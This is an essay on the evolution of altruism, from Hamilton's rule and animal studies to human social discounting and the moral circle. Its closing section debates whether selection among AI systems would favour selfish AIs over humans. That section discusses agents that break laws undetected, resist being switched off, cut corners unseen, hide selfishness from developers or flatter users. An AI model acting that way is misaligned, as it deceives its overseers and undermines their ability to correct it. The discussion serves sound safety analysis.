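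Relatedness (r) is negative when two individuals match less often than random pairs do. If random pairs match half the time and a particular pair matches 40 percent of the time, r is −0.2. Selection can then favour harming the other individual even at a loss to oneself, which biologists call spite. An act that takes 1 point from the actor and 6 from the other individual has a b of −6, so rb is 1.2, which is more than the 1 point the actor loses. Patel, West and Biernaskie's *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (2020) shows mathematically that spite can evolve only if individuals direct the harm at those less similar to themselves. Skyrms's *E. coli* do this by making a poison that kills other strains but spares their own.

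The formula doesn't require a common ancestor. In principle, a variant could give its carriers a green beard and a tendency to help anyone else with a green beard, and two carriers from unrelated families would then have a positive r. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general version of Hamilton's rule applies to every case of natural selection, so what it explains is debatable. If rb exceeds c in some population, helping will spread, but you still have to find out why help reaches other carriers so often.

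### Neighbours as kin and as rivals

The simplest way for help to reach other carriers of a helpful variant is for animals to settle near their birthplace. Offspring that inherit the variant then live near each other, so a carrier that helps whoever is nearby will often help another carrier, even if it can't recognise its kin.

But neighbours also compete for the same food and nest sites. Helping your sister raise more young achieves little if they then displace your own. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how the benefit of helping relatives balances against this competition in "viscous" populations, where animals move little from their birthplace. In his model, each patch of land has room for N breeding females. A helper gives up c offspring and adds a total of b offspring to the patch, shared equally among all N females, including herself. Each daughter stays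 on the patch with probability s and otherwise leaves for a distant one. The daughters on each patch then compete for its N places.

In the version without sex, a mother's young are genetically identical to her, so her loss counts in full. Let R be her average relatedness to the young on her patch, including her own. The benefit then counts as bR. However, each of the b − c additional young stays with probability s and takes a place from some other individual, which comes from the same patch with probability s. Competition therefore subtracts s²(b − c)R, and selection favours helping if

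bR − c − s²(b − c)R > 0.

With five females on each patch and a cost of 1, this gives the following results.

| Daughters that stay | R | Benefit needed if competition didn't matter | Benefit needed with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| Half | 0.25 | 4 | 5 |
| Nine in ten | 0.57 | 1.8 | 5 |

When more daughters stay, neighbours are more closely related, but the added competition between relatives exactly cancels the advantage. However many stay, selection favours helping only if the total benefit exceeds five times the cost. The helper's own one-fifth share is then greater than her cost, so she isn't being altruistic.

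Hamilton himself mentioned this difficulty in 1964 and again in 1971, as Taylor (1992) notes in a companion paper. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) preserves Hamilton's rule by measuring relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population. By that measure, the neighbours in Taylor's model count as unrelated, even if they share a recent ancestor.

Whether competition among relatives cancels the benefit of helping them depends on when the help takes place. If the young help each other just before they scatter, they help their kin and then compete mostly with strangers. Taylor found that selection can then favour help that leaves the helper worse off. If each female has four young, helping spreads as soon as a helper's own share of the benefit makes up for a quarter of what it gives up by helping. Living among relatives therefore favours altruism most when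 those who receive the help later compete elsewhere.

### Ground squirrels and robots

Belding's ground squirrels live in mountain meadows in the western United States and call repeatedly when a predatory mammal approaches. *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls* (Sherman, 1977) reports observations of a California population over three summers. Researchers had been marking these squirrels since 1969, so Sherman knew their ages and how they were related through their mothers. In 3,082 hours, he and his assistants saw a predator and marked squirrels together 102 times.

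Calling was dangerous, since predators stalked or chased 13 percent of the callers (14 of 107) and 5 percent of the silent squirrels (8 of 168). Most of the callers were female. At least one squirrel called on 40 of the 47 occasions when only females were present, compared with 4 of the 22 when only males were. Daughters settle near their mothers and sisters, while sons move away, so a female usually has close relatives within earshot and an adult male usually doesn't.

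Kinship also mattered among females. Breeding females with a living mother or sister, but no living female descendants, called on 13 of 18 occasions, compared with 3 of 17 for breeding females with no known living relatives. Since both groups were breeding, protecting their own young doesn't explain the difference. Sherman found a similar gap between females with a living daughter or granddaughter and those without relatives, although age might explain part of it, because older females called more and have had more time to produce daughters. Older females are less likely to have a living mother, though, so age is a worse explanation for the first result.

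Sherman considered five other explanations for the calls. Calling did not deter predators, and callers did not make themselves safer by causing a panic. Reciprocity would explain why females called more than males, since females live near the same neighbours for years. But females without living kin tended to stay quiet even among unrelated females who could have returned the favour. Sherman could not distinguish the effect of helping kin from that of helping the group, because a female's neighbours were mostly her relatives.

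Sherman's figures are good evidence that animals are more likely to call when they have relatives nearby. They don't test Hamilton's rule, because he could not measure how many offspring were lost or saved because of a call. Few field studies have managed this. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) used long-term records of a small bird that helps raise other birds' young, and showed that helping lowers the helpers' own survival. They note that hardly anyone has tested the rule in vertebrates that breed this way.

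*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) avoided the problem by using a simulation in which the researchers set the costs and benefits. Small wheeled robots, in groups of eight, had to find food items and push them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep a reward or have one divided among the other seven. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network that controlled its wheels and decided whether it shared. The genes began as random numbers, and robots that collected more reward had a better chance of passing on their genes.

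The experimenters controlled relatedness (r) by copying robots. A group with seven copies of one robot and one of another had an r of 0.75, because two members picked at random were copies of each other three times in four. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for each combination for 500 generations.

Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, though populations drifted in different directions. Unrelated robots kept almost all their food, even when sharing would have given the others a hundred times what the sharer lost. The robots had no memory of past encounters, so they couldn't have reciprocated.

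This is the cleanest evidence for the rule, and Waibel and colleagues take it to show that the principle extends to synthetic organisms with heritable traits. The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, whereas the usual derivation assumes small ones. But the value of sharing in the simulation never depended on what the other robots did, as it often does in nature. That dependence is one reason biologists find b and c so hard to measure.

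*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar result for pairs of robots. Robots paired with clones evolved to help each other a great deal. Those paired with random partners helped less than they would have by accident, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

### Familiar partners

Unlike these robots, many animals can remember who has helped them. A vampire bat that fails to find a meal may get regurgitated blood from a roost-mate. Wilkinson's early study of wild bats, *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that sharing depended equally on how closely two bats were related and on how much opportunity they had to return the favour.

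Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, then tested this under controlled conditions, with a mixture of relatives and non-relatives that were all equally familiar with each other. Over two years, they withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, and got others to feed them on 48 days. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat, which was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 percent were unrelated, close to the 67 percent expected if kinship made no difference. Donors started the feeding more often than recipients did, so hungry bats weren't simply pestering others into feeding them.

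These results are correlations, so they don't establish that a bat would stop feeding a partner that stopped feeding it. Carter and Wilkinson acknowledge this in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* Bats that feed each other also groom each other, so they may be maintaining a long-term bond rather than following a rule as strict as tit-for-tat.

Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, put a hungry vampire bat in a lit cage on the floor, so that donors had to leave their dark roost to feed it. The donors gave less food, gave it less often, and favoured their relatives more. We would expect this from Hamilton's rule, since a higher c rules out help for distant relatives before it rules out help for close ones.

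Researchers disagree about how common reciprocity is among animals. *Game theory in biology* cites a review that found firm evidence of it to be rare. But reciprocity is harder to detect than favouritism towards kin. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* points out that researchers need far more observations to detect favours that animals return years later. Kinship may therefore appear to predominate partly because most studies are short.

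### Generosity inside the group and hostility outside it

Webster and colleagues observe that a mother bear that attacks a predator to protect her cubs is altruistic and aggressive at once. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked whether the same combination could evolve between groups of people. They call it parochial altruism, which means taking risks or making sacrifices to harm outsiders in ways that benefit one's own group.

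They simulated 20 groups, each with 26 members of one generation, a group size they considered realistic for humans before about 7,000 years ago. Each member was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 for the group, and its own share of that benefit was less than 0.001. When two groups met peacefully, only their tolerant members benefited. Altruism and hostility were therefore both handicaps in peacetime.

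War changed this for people who had both traits, because only they fought. Hostile meetings were more likely to lead to war when one group had many more fighters. For example, if fighters made up 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, war broke out one time in five. On each side, 14 percent of the fighters died. If the stronger group won, half of the losing group's survivors died too, and the winners' children took their places.

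The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4 percent of people were parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor hostility could have lasted without the other. Even in wartime, most fighters would have left more offspring if they hadn't been fighters. Fighting spread because of correlation, as in Skyrms's account. Evenly matched groups avoided war, so fighters mostly fought groups with fewer fighters, and the gains from winning went largely to other fighters.

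The result holds with a plausible amount of killing. In the model, war killed 3.6 percent of the warlike population in each generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans. But larger groups or more migration made parochial altruism rarer, and Choi and Bowles say nobody has found genes for altruism or parochialism. They also stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. Their model shows only that generosity and hostility could have evolved together.

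Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, reach a related conclusion about what individuals value rather than how they behave. They also model people living in small groups with limited migration, and ask which preferences, once established, no rival preference could displace. These preferences include some weight on other group members' payoffs, like the w in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The weight is negative if the risk of conflict between groups is low, because the people nearby are mainly rivals, and positive if the risk is high enough.

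This is one way w could rise above zero without anyone assuming benevolence at the start. But the agents in the model only behave as if they had such preferences, and the positive weight applies to members of their own group. Alger and colleagues also find that preferences can be less friendly when they are learned from others than when they are inherited genetically, because neighbours then compete for followers.

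### Help that does not follow kinship

In some species, relatedness poorly predicts who helps whom. Banded mongooses raise their pups in shared litters, and an adult escort looks after each pup. Vitikainen, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Biased escorts*, found no sign that adults paired with the pups most closely related to them, although males spent more time escorting when they were more closely related to their pup.

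Humans often help distant relatives more than Hamilton's rule seems to allow. In a University of Utah news article, Siegel describes the anthropologist Doug Jones's explanation. Suppose two brothers can each help a third, giving him a benefit b at a cost of 1 to the helper. Brothers have a relatedness of 1/2, so if each decides alone, he should help only if b is more than 2. But suppose one brother offers to help only if the other does too. Together they give the third brother 2b, which counts as b to each of them. The cost counts as 1.5, because each counts his own cost in full and the other's as half. They should therefore agree to help if b is more than 1.5.

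Jones extended the idea to simulated societies of tens to hundreds of people, in which helping distant kin improved a person's reputation and brought help from others. When some people followed a compromise between expecting repayment and not expecting it, those who helped without expecting repayment came to predominate. Without that compromise, whichever rule was more common at the start prevailed. Jones says the effect requires people to be kin and that the mathematics doesn't work for groups as large as nations.

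Animals can also help others because they depend on them. In one species of cichlid fish, subordinate females care for the young of the dominant pair. *Helpful Female Subordinate Cichlids Are More Likely to Reproduce* interprets this care as given in exchange for access to a breeding shelter, which a subordinate needs to lay her own eggs. Females that help more are more likely to reproduce. The dominants don't reciprocate in kind, since the amount of care they gave the subordinates' young was unrelated to the amount they received. A subordinate that could find a shelter elsewhere would presumably have less reason to help.

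Different species can help each other without being kin, and biologists call this mutualism when both benefit. Bees, for example, pollinate the flowers they collect nectar from. Hamilton's rule allows for this, because an act that benefits the actor has a negative c, so selection favours it even when r is zero. Mobbing, in which small birds gang up to drive away a predator, often involves several species and doesn't require any bird to remember past favours. According to *Game theory in biology*, a parent with a nest nearby often starts the attack, and the birds that join later face less danger and share the benefit of removing the predator.

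Such arrangements can be very stable, but neither species gives anything up for the other. Some orchids provide no nectar but get bees to pollinate them by looking like flowers that do.

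## How human generosity changes with social distance

Natural selection can favour helping relatives and neighbours over strangers, but the theory doesn't predict how generous a particular species will be to outsiders. The best data on this come from humans, because researchers can ask them to give up money or endure pain for others at different social distances. Social distance is how close or remote a person feels another to be. These experiments measure generosity, which is only indirect evidence of benevolence, since people may also give out of duty or because they expect something back.

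### The list of 100 people

Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin developed the standard experiment with American undergraduates and reported it in *Social Discounting* (2006). Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the closest at number 1, and make hypothetical choices about the people at certain ranks, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In a typical version, a participant first chooses between $85 for themselves and $75 for the person at a given rank. The participant's amount then falls in steps of $10 to $5, while the other person's amount stays at $75. If the participant would keep $75 but give up $65, researchers take the midpoint, $70, as the most the participant would forgo for that person.

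Jones and Rachlin found that this amount falls as rank increases, a pattern called social discounting. The amounts followed a hyperbola:

v = V/(1 + kN).

Here v is the amount forgone for the person at rank N, V is the curve's value at a distance of zero, and k measures how steeply generosity falls. The table uses V = $80 and k = 0.05.

| Rank (N) | Amount forgone (v) | v as a share of $75 |
|---|---|---|
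| 1 | $76 | 1.02 |
| 5 | $64 | 0.85 |
| 20 | $40 | 0.53 |
| 50 | $23 | 0.30 |
| 100 | $13 | 0.18 |

The last column is roughly the w of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the weight a player gives to another's gain relative to its own. Cooperating with a cooperator in a single round was the better choice once w exceeded 2/3. On this curve, w exceeds 2/3 only for people at ranks 1 to 11. The person at rank 100 still has some weight, unlike the humans in Thompson's model, because a hyperbola falls quickly at first and then flattens out. If generosity instead halved every 20 ranks, it would fall to $2.50 at rank 100.

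According to the curve, people would give up $76 to provide $75 to the person at rank 1. Some people make choices like this, even though they could take the larger sum and hand it over themselves. They may want to avoid the trouble of handing it over, but *Social discounting of pain* reports that people also put those closest to them ahead of themselves when the outcome is pain, which can't be handed over. The same study separates the rate at which concern falls with distance from a general level of altruism that doesn't depend on distance. Two people could therefore have the same rate, k, and still treat strangers very differently.

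### How far the curve varies

Forced choices between two amounts may not include the division a person would prefer. Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, therefore let 51 Chinese and 51 French students divide sums of money however they liked. The students named real people for ranks 1 to 20, and the researchers paid out a tenth of one randomly chosen division. For ranks 50 and 100, which stood for strangers, the money went to charity.

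The Chinese students gave 84 percent to the person at rank 1, 36 percent at rank 20 and 7 percent at rank 100. The French students gave 67, 36 and 8 percent at the same ranks. The two groups differed reliably only at the first three ranks, and the difference came from how they treated family members.

The hyperbola was not the best-fitting curve for either group. Ishii and Eisen (2018), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, also got a better fit for Japanese and German participants by adding an exponent to the hyperbola. The evidence that generosity falls with social distance is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula. Comparisons of how steeply it falls in different countries have been inconsistent. According to Liu and colleagues, two earlier studies found that generosity fell more steeply among Western students than Asian students, one found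 the reverse, and others found no significant difference.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, reviewed 43 groups of participants from comparable studies and found that all but three were made up of Americans, university students or both. They then ran an adapted version of the experiment with 40 American students, 200 people in rural Bangladesh and 44 in rural Indonesia. Participants listed and ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their household. They then made choices about five of these people, knowing that the researchers would carry out one choice. The stakes were worth between half a day's and a full day's wage, in rice for the Bangladeshis and in money for everyone else.

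The American students gave up less for people lower on their lists, as usual. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, rank made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for relatedness and need. At all three sites, people gave up more for recipients they considered needier than themselves than for those they considered less needy.

The test appears to have worked in the villages, even though 160 of the 200 Bangladeshis gave nothing to anyone and most of the villagers who did give made inconsistent choices. The same choices showed the effect of need, and people's rankings agreed with a separate measure of closeness. Dropping those who gave nothing didn't change the result. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that local norms may explain it. In the Bangladeshi villages, people frown on giving to someone who isn't in need, because it signals superiority. Indonesians expect one another to share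 windfalls, especially with the needy.

The result suggests that no single curve describes all humans, and that need can matter more than closeness among the people someone already knows. It doesn't show that these villagers treat strangers like their own children, because the lists stopped at rank 20 and left out people's own households. By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe a study in which Kenyan nomads shared very little with anyone, including close family.

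### Enduring pain for relatives

Giving away an experimenter's money leaves people no worse off than when they arrived, so Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, asked participants to endure pain for someone else's benefit. Each participant sat against a wall without a chair, with thighs and calves at right angles, for as long as they could. This becomes steadily more painful, and much more so after about 100 seconds. The longer the participant held the position, the more money the researchers sent to a particular person named beforehand.

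In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students held the position on successive days to earn money for themselves and for relatives of different closeness, at 40p for every 20 seconds. They held it longest for themselves. They held it longer for a parent or sibling (relatedness 1/2) than for relatives such as aunts and grandparents (1/4), but not longer for those relatives than for cousins (1/8). The men held it longer for cousins than for the relatives in the 1/4 group.

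A second experiment, with 40 students in London, raised the pay to 70p and added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. The students again tended to hold out longer for recipients more closely related to them, though not reliably longer for themselves than for a parent or sibling. The researchers also tested Zulu participants in South Africa, and *Kinship and altruism* reports that people in both cultures took on more pain for closer relatives.

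The times didn't track relatedness exactly, and there is little reason to expect them to, because the pain rises so sharply that a participant with half the motivation might give up only a few seconds earlier. The stakes were also small, since 100 seconds of discomfort earned a relative £2 in the first experiment. The study is therefore good evidence that people will endure pain to help relatives and that they favour closer ones, but weak evidence of how much more they value closer relatives. It also couldn't test Hamilton's rule directly, because the rule is expressed in numbers of offspring rather than pounds and seconds.

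### Kinship, familiarity and expected return

People usually know their close relatives better than their distant ones and can expect more help from them. A preference for kin could therefore be a preference for familiar people, or for people who will return the favour. Only a handful of social discounting experiments have examined kinship, according to *Putting a premium on altruism*, which reports an experiment with South African students. Liu and colleagues found that both the Chinese and the French students gave more to family members even after accounting for how close they ranked each person, which suggests that kinship has an effect of its own.

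Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people travelled further to see closer relatives. Among distant relatives, relatedness made no difference once the researchers controlled for emotional closeness. But people travelled further for parents, children and siblings than for other relatives they felt equally close to.

However, closer relatedness doesn't always bring more warmth. In two studies in *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression* (Khan, Brewer and Archer, 2020), people felt no closer to full siblings than to half siblings, and reported more conflict and physical aggression with full siblings. Full siblings usually share a home and compete for the same parents, so their conflict may be the human version of the rivalry between related neighbours in Taylor's model.

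Culture also influences who counts as family. Some languages use the same word for a brother and for a father's brother's son. McNamara and Henrich (2016) point out that kinship norms can group or separate classes of relatives regardless of genetics, and so direct help towards people who are not close genetic relatives.

Expected return can't explain all of the favouritism towards close people. Tiokhin and colleagues paid recipients without saying who the money came from, and the American students in their study still gave up more for those they felt closest to. Madsen and colleagues sent a note explaining where the money came from to recipients, who could therefore have repaid the students. But in one experiment they tried to rule out reciprocity by asking participants whether they had received help from each recipient or expected to.

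*When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?* (Maroo and Vemuri, 2026) presents evidence that points more towards expected return. The study had 51 pairs of students play three games. Fifteen pairs were close friends, ten were acquaintances and the rest were strangers. In the first game, one player divided 100 coins and the other had no say. In the second, the other player could reject the division, leaving both with nothing. Friends and strangers made similar offers in both games.

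In the third game, the players took turns choosing whether to take a pot of coins or double it and pass it to their partner. Whoever took the pot got 65 percent of it and the partner got the rest. Friends kept passing for longer than strangers, and expected their partners to do so too. Maroo and Vemuri conclude that social ties matter when people have to anticipate what a particular partner will do.

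However, passing wasn't much of a sacrifice in this game. A player who took the first pot got 65 coins, while one who passed would get 70 even if the partner took the next pot. The friends may simply have been better at building up the pot together. With only fifteen pairs of friends, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference in the first two games.

### Darwin and Singer on widening concern

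Even if people always care more about those close to them, how much they care about everyone else could change. Charles Darwin thought it would grow. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) summarizes his account in *The Descent of Man*. Social animals first feel sympathy, but only for members of their own group. Humans can also remember times when they put themselves first, and feel ashamed. Language then lets a community state rules of conduct and praise or blame people according to whether they follow them.

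In the last stage of Darwin's account, small tribes join to form larger communities, and each person can see by "the simplest reason" that he should extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met. After that, he thought, only "an artificial barrier" keeps those sympathies from reaching people of all nations. He expected them eventually to reach all beings that can feel.

The moral circle is the set of beings that someone considers worthy of moral concern, with those who matter most at the centre. In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that this circle has widened from family and tribe to nation and race, and is beginning to include all of humanity, because people can recognise by reasoning that a stranger's suffering matters too.

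None of this contradicts the experiments, which measure generosity at one moment. Darwin and Singer expect the hyperbola's V to rise or its k to fall. If k fell from 0.05 to 0.01 while V stayed at $80, people would still favour those closest to them, but they would forgo $40 instead of $13 for the person at rank 100.

Some people are unusually generous to strangers. A few donate a kidney to someone they have never met, with no prospect of repayment. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* compares six groups of extraordinary altruists with ordinary people on a social discounting task and finds that the altruists value the welfare of distant others more. Such people are too rare to affect the average curve much, but they show that a much flatter curve is psychologically possible for humans.

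### Judgements about who must help

Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, review evidence that older children sometimes have narrower moral circles than younger ones, the opposite of what we might expect if learning to reason widens the circle. In one study, children aged five to ten heard stories about a child who had fallen over or was hungry, and judged whether a bystander had to help. Younger children in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to. Older German and American children thought that only parents did. Older Indian and Japanese children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help, and older Ugandan children were more likely to think so than younger ones.

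Physical distance shows a similar pattern, at least in the United States. Younger children there are more likely than older children and adults to think a bystander must help someone in need, whether that person is nearby or far away. American adults also tend to blame someone who helps a stranger instead of a family member. Many people evidently regard favouring their family as a duty rather than a bias that better reasoning would remove.

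Children can say that a bystander should help without giving up anything themselves, and the stories about strangers and distance didn't require a choice between two people in need. Marshall and colleagues suggest that young children may not yet understand that helping one person can leave less for another. In some studies where children had to give up their own stickers, older children were more generous to strangers than younger ones were. Other studies find that children become more selective with age, and Marshall and colleagues consider the evidence on behaviour too unclear to draw a conclusion.

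The differences between countries suggest that growing up doesn't have to narrow people's concern. They are weaker evidence against Singer's account of history, since a society could widen its norms over several generations even if each child became more selective with age.

### Why concern might widen

Political history partly supports Darwin. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* cites evidence that since the early 1980s governments have increasingly respected people's rights not to suffer torture, arbitrary imprisonment or execution. The share of countries that were democracies reached about 59 percent by 2016, although another count put it at 48 percent in 2019. But people who campaign for rights and votes usually want them for themselves too, so the spread of these institutions doesn't necessarily reflect concern for others.

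Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest. He adds that as societies become richer, they get better at suppressing violence, and that people in these conditions find it easier to empathise with others.

Cofnas is partly replying to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who defend universal benevolence, the principle that we have reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. They argue that natural selection can't explain why anyone believes this, so the belief must come from reason. Cofnas answers with an account of how people could have come to believe it without grasping any moral truth. He admits that his account is speculative, but he thinks every other evolutionary or naturalistic explanation of moral beliefs is too.

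How people treat each other doesn't easily distinguish these explanations, because most people can trade, vote or fight back. How people treat animals is a better test. Some animals are useful to humans, but they can't bargain, and most can do little to punish mistreatment. Humans might be in a similar position with an AI that no longer needed them.

If mutual gain widens concern, we would expect people to look after animals only as far as this makes the animals more useful. A farmer would feed a working horse but not one too old to work. If argument widens concern, we would expect people to protect animals based on whether they can suffer, and so to protect pigs as well as dogs.

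Institutions could also widen concern. Cofnas thinks that in early human groups, coalitions of the majority imposed moral norms by force, and that a society's norms still depend largely on the balance of power among its factions. Animals can't join a faction, so on this view they will get protection when enough powerful humans want them to have it, and could lose it when those humans lose influence.

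*The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* favours cultural selection, in which some ideas spread because people are more inclined to adopt them. People may adopt an idea because it appeals to them, or copy it from those they admire or from the majority. Darwin anticipated part of this when he wrote that once a few people practise a wider sympathy, it spreads to the young through instruction and example. Concern for animals that give nothing back could spread this way. It would probably be uneven, though, and stronger for animals whose suffering is easy to picture, and it could go out of fashion.

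The law has begun to protect some animals for their own sake. In 2000 the High Court of Kerala, in India, ruled that circus animals are entitled to a dignified existence. In 2005 Australia banned experiments on non-human apes unless they are in the animal's own interest, and in 2015 an Argentinian court recognised an orangutan named Sandra as having basic rights. Mutual gain explains these decisions poorly, because the animals had nothing to offer in exchange.

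Argument and cultural selection both do better, and they are hard to tell apart. When the sociologist James Jasper and his team surveyed more than 300 people at two American animal rights demonstrations in 1988, 72 percent said that things they had read were very important in drawing them into the movement. But that literature relied heavily on shocking pictures, such as cats with electrodes in their heads, so its readers may have responded to the images as much as to the reasoning.

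Self-interest still seems to limit how far this concern goes. Few people lose anything when a court protects an orangutan, but protecting farm animals to the same degree would change what most people eat. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. In one study that Marshall and colleagues describe, children aged five to nine tended to save ten pigs over one person, while adults saved one person over a hundred pigs. In another, adults were more likely than children to ignore information about an animal's intelligence if it belonged to a species that people usually eat. An argument based on what animals can think or feel should apply to them whether or not people want to eat them.

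## Whether selection among AI systems would favour their own kind over humans

Natural selection has made many animals most helpful to their relatives and neighbours. If selection also acts on AI systems, they might come to favour one another over humans, even if no designer wanted this. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will act on AI systems and that humans would probably lose out.

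### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply outside biology. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users as it failed on more and more websites, while Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology.

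AI systems also meet the conditions. Companies adapt models to different jobs, so the models vary. Developers modify old models or reuse their data and training methods, so new models resemble old ones even without direct copying. Customers adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks adds that AI systems could pass through millions of generations in a human lifetime, which would give selection ample time to work.

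This establishes that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread, meaning behaviour that propagates a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to be selfish. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when it is profitable and they are unlikely to be caught, so they will tend to spread. A system that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off, and a system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is actually useful.

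He then considers whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would protect humans. Reciprocity would protect them only while they had something to offer. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return. AI systems could likewise keep exchanging favours with each other after humans had nothing left to offer.

Kin selection looks even less likely to favour AI systems that help humans. If AI systems have a relatedness of zero to humans, then under Hamilton's rule selection would not favour helping a human at any loss to the AI, however large the benefit to the human. Between identical copies, which have a relatedness of 1, selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want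 AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, would favour including humans only if they made the group more effective. Hendrycks notes that adding members to a jury can improve its verdicts, but not if the new members are toddlers. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious towards outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees and in Choi and Bowles's simulations of war.

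Hendrycks also discusses Singer's idea that reasoning widens moral concern, but thinks this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. An AI that wanted to maximise pleasure might conclude that humans take up space that happier machines could use.

The arguments about reciprocity and groups depend on humans becoming useless to AI systems, as the sceptics' arguments did. Selection makes them somewhat stronger, because systems that spend resources on useless humans would spread less even if no AI worked out that humans were useless. This assumes that people don't make more copies of the systems that help them, though at present they usually do. Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable. He recommends better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperative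 AI systems band together against exploitative ones.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that AI systems will therefore be selfish. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. On this view, selfishness is typical of blind selection, in which no agent with foresight chooses who reproduces.

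Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

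Domestication can also override kinship. Some breeds of dog guard sheep against wolves, although dogs are much more closely related to wolves than to sheep. People fed and bred the dogs that guarded well, so guarding helped those dogs reproduce, and selection favoured it. People could breed AI systems to protect humans in the same way, as long as people kept control of the breeding.

Competition between companies might weaken that control. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers or regulators demanded safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little about how it works. But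 breeders worked successfully for centuries without understanding genetics, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with aviation is less reassuring where failures are hard to see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but an agent that cuts corners undetected may look like an unusually good worker. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters".

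A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that agents that cut corners win 10 percent more work than honest agents, and that companies therefore make 10 percent more copies of them in each generation. Developers discover a fraction d of the corner-cutters in each generation and discard them. Corner-cutting then spreads if

1.1(1 − d) > 1, or d < 0.09, approximately.

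If developers never discover the agents that cut corners, the ratio of those agents to honest ones grows almost sevenfold in 20 generations. If they discover one in five each generation, the ratio falls to about 8 percent of its starting value. Selection can therefore work for or against humans, depending on what developers can detect and whether they act on it.

A system that understood how developers were selecting it might hide its selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already. Selection could produce selfishness gradually only if each generation became slightly more selfish than the last and developers never responded effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

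This is a good reply to a story that begins with a scheming AI, but developers can also reward bad traits by mistake. Hendrycks notes that people train AI systems to say what people believe is true, which favours flattery when people are wrong. Flattery could increase over many generations even if no system had a hidden goal. Selection might therefore produce domesticated AI systems that please their developers rather than benefit them.

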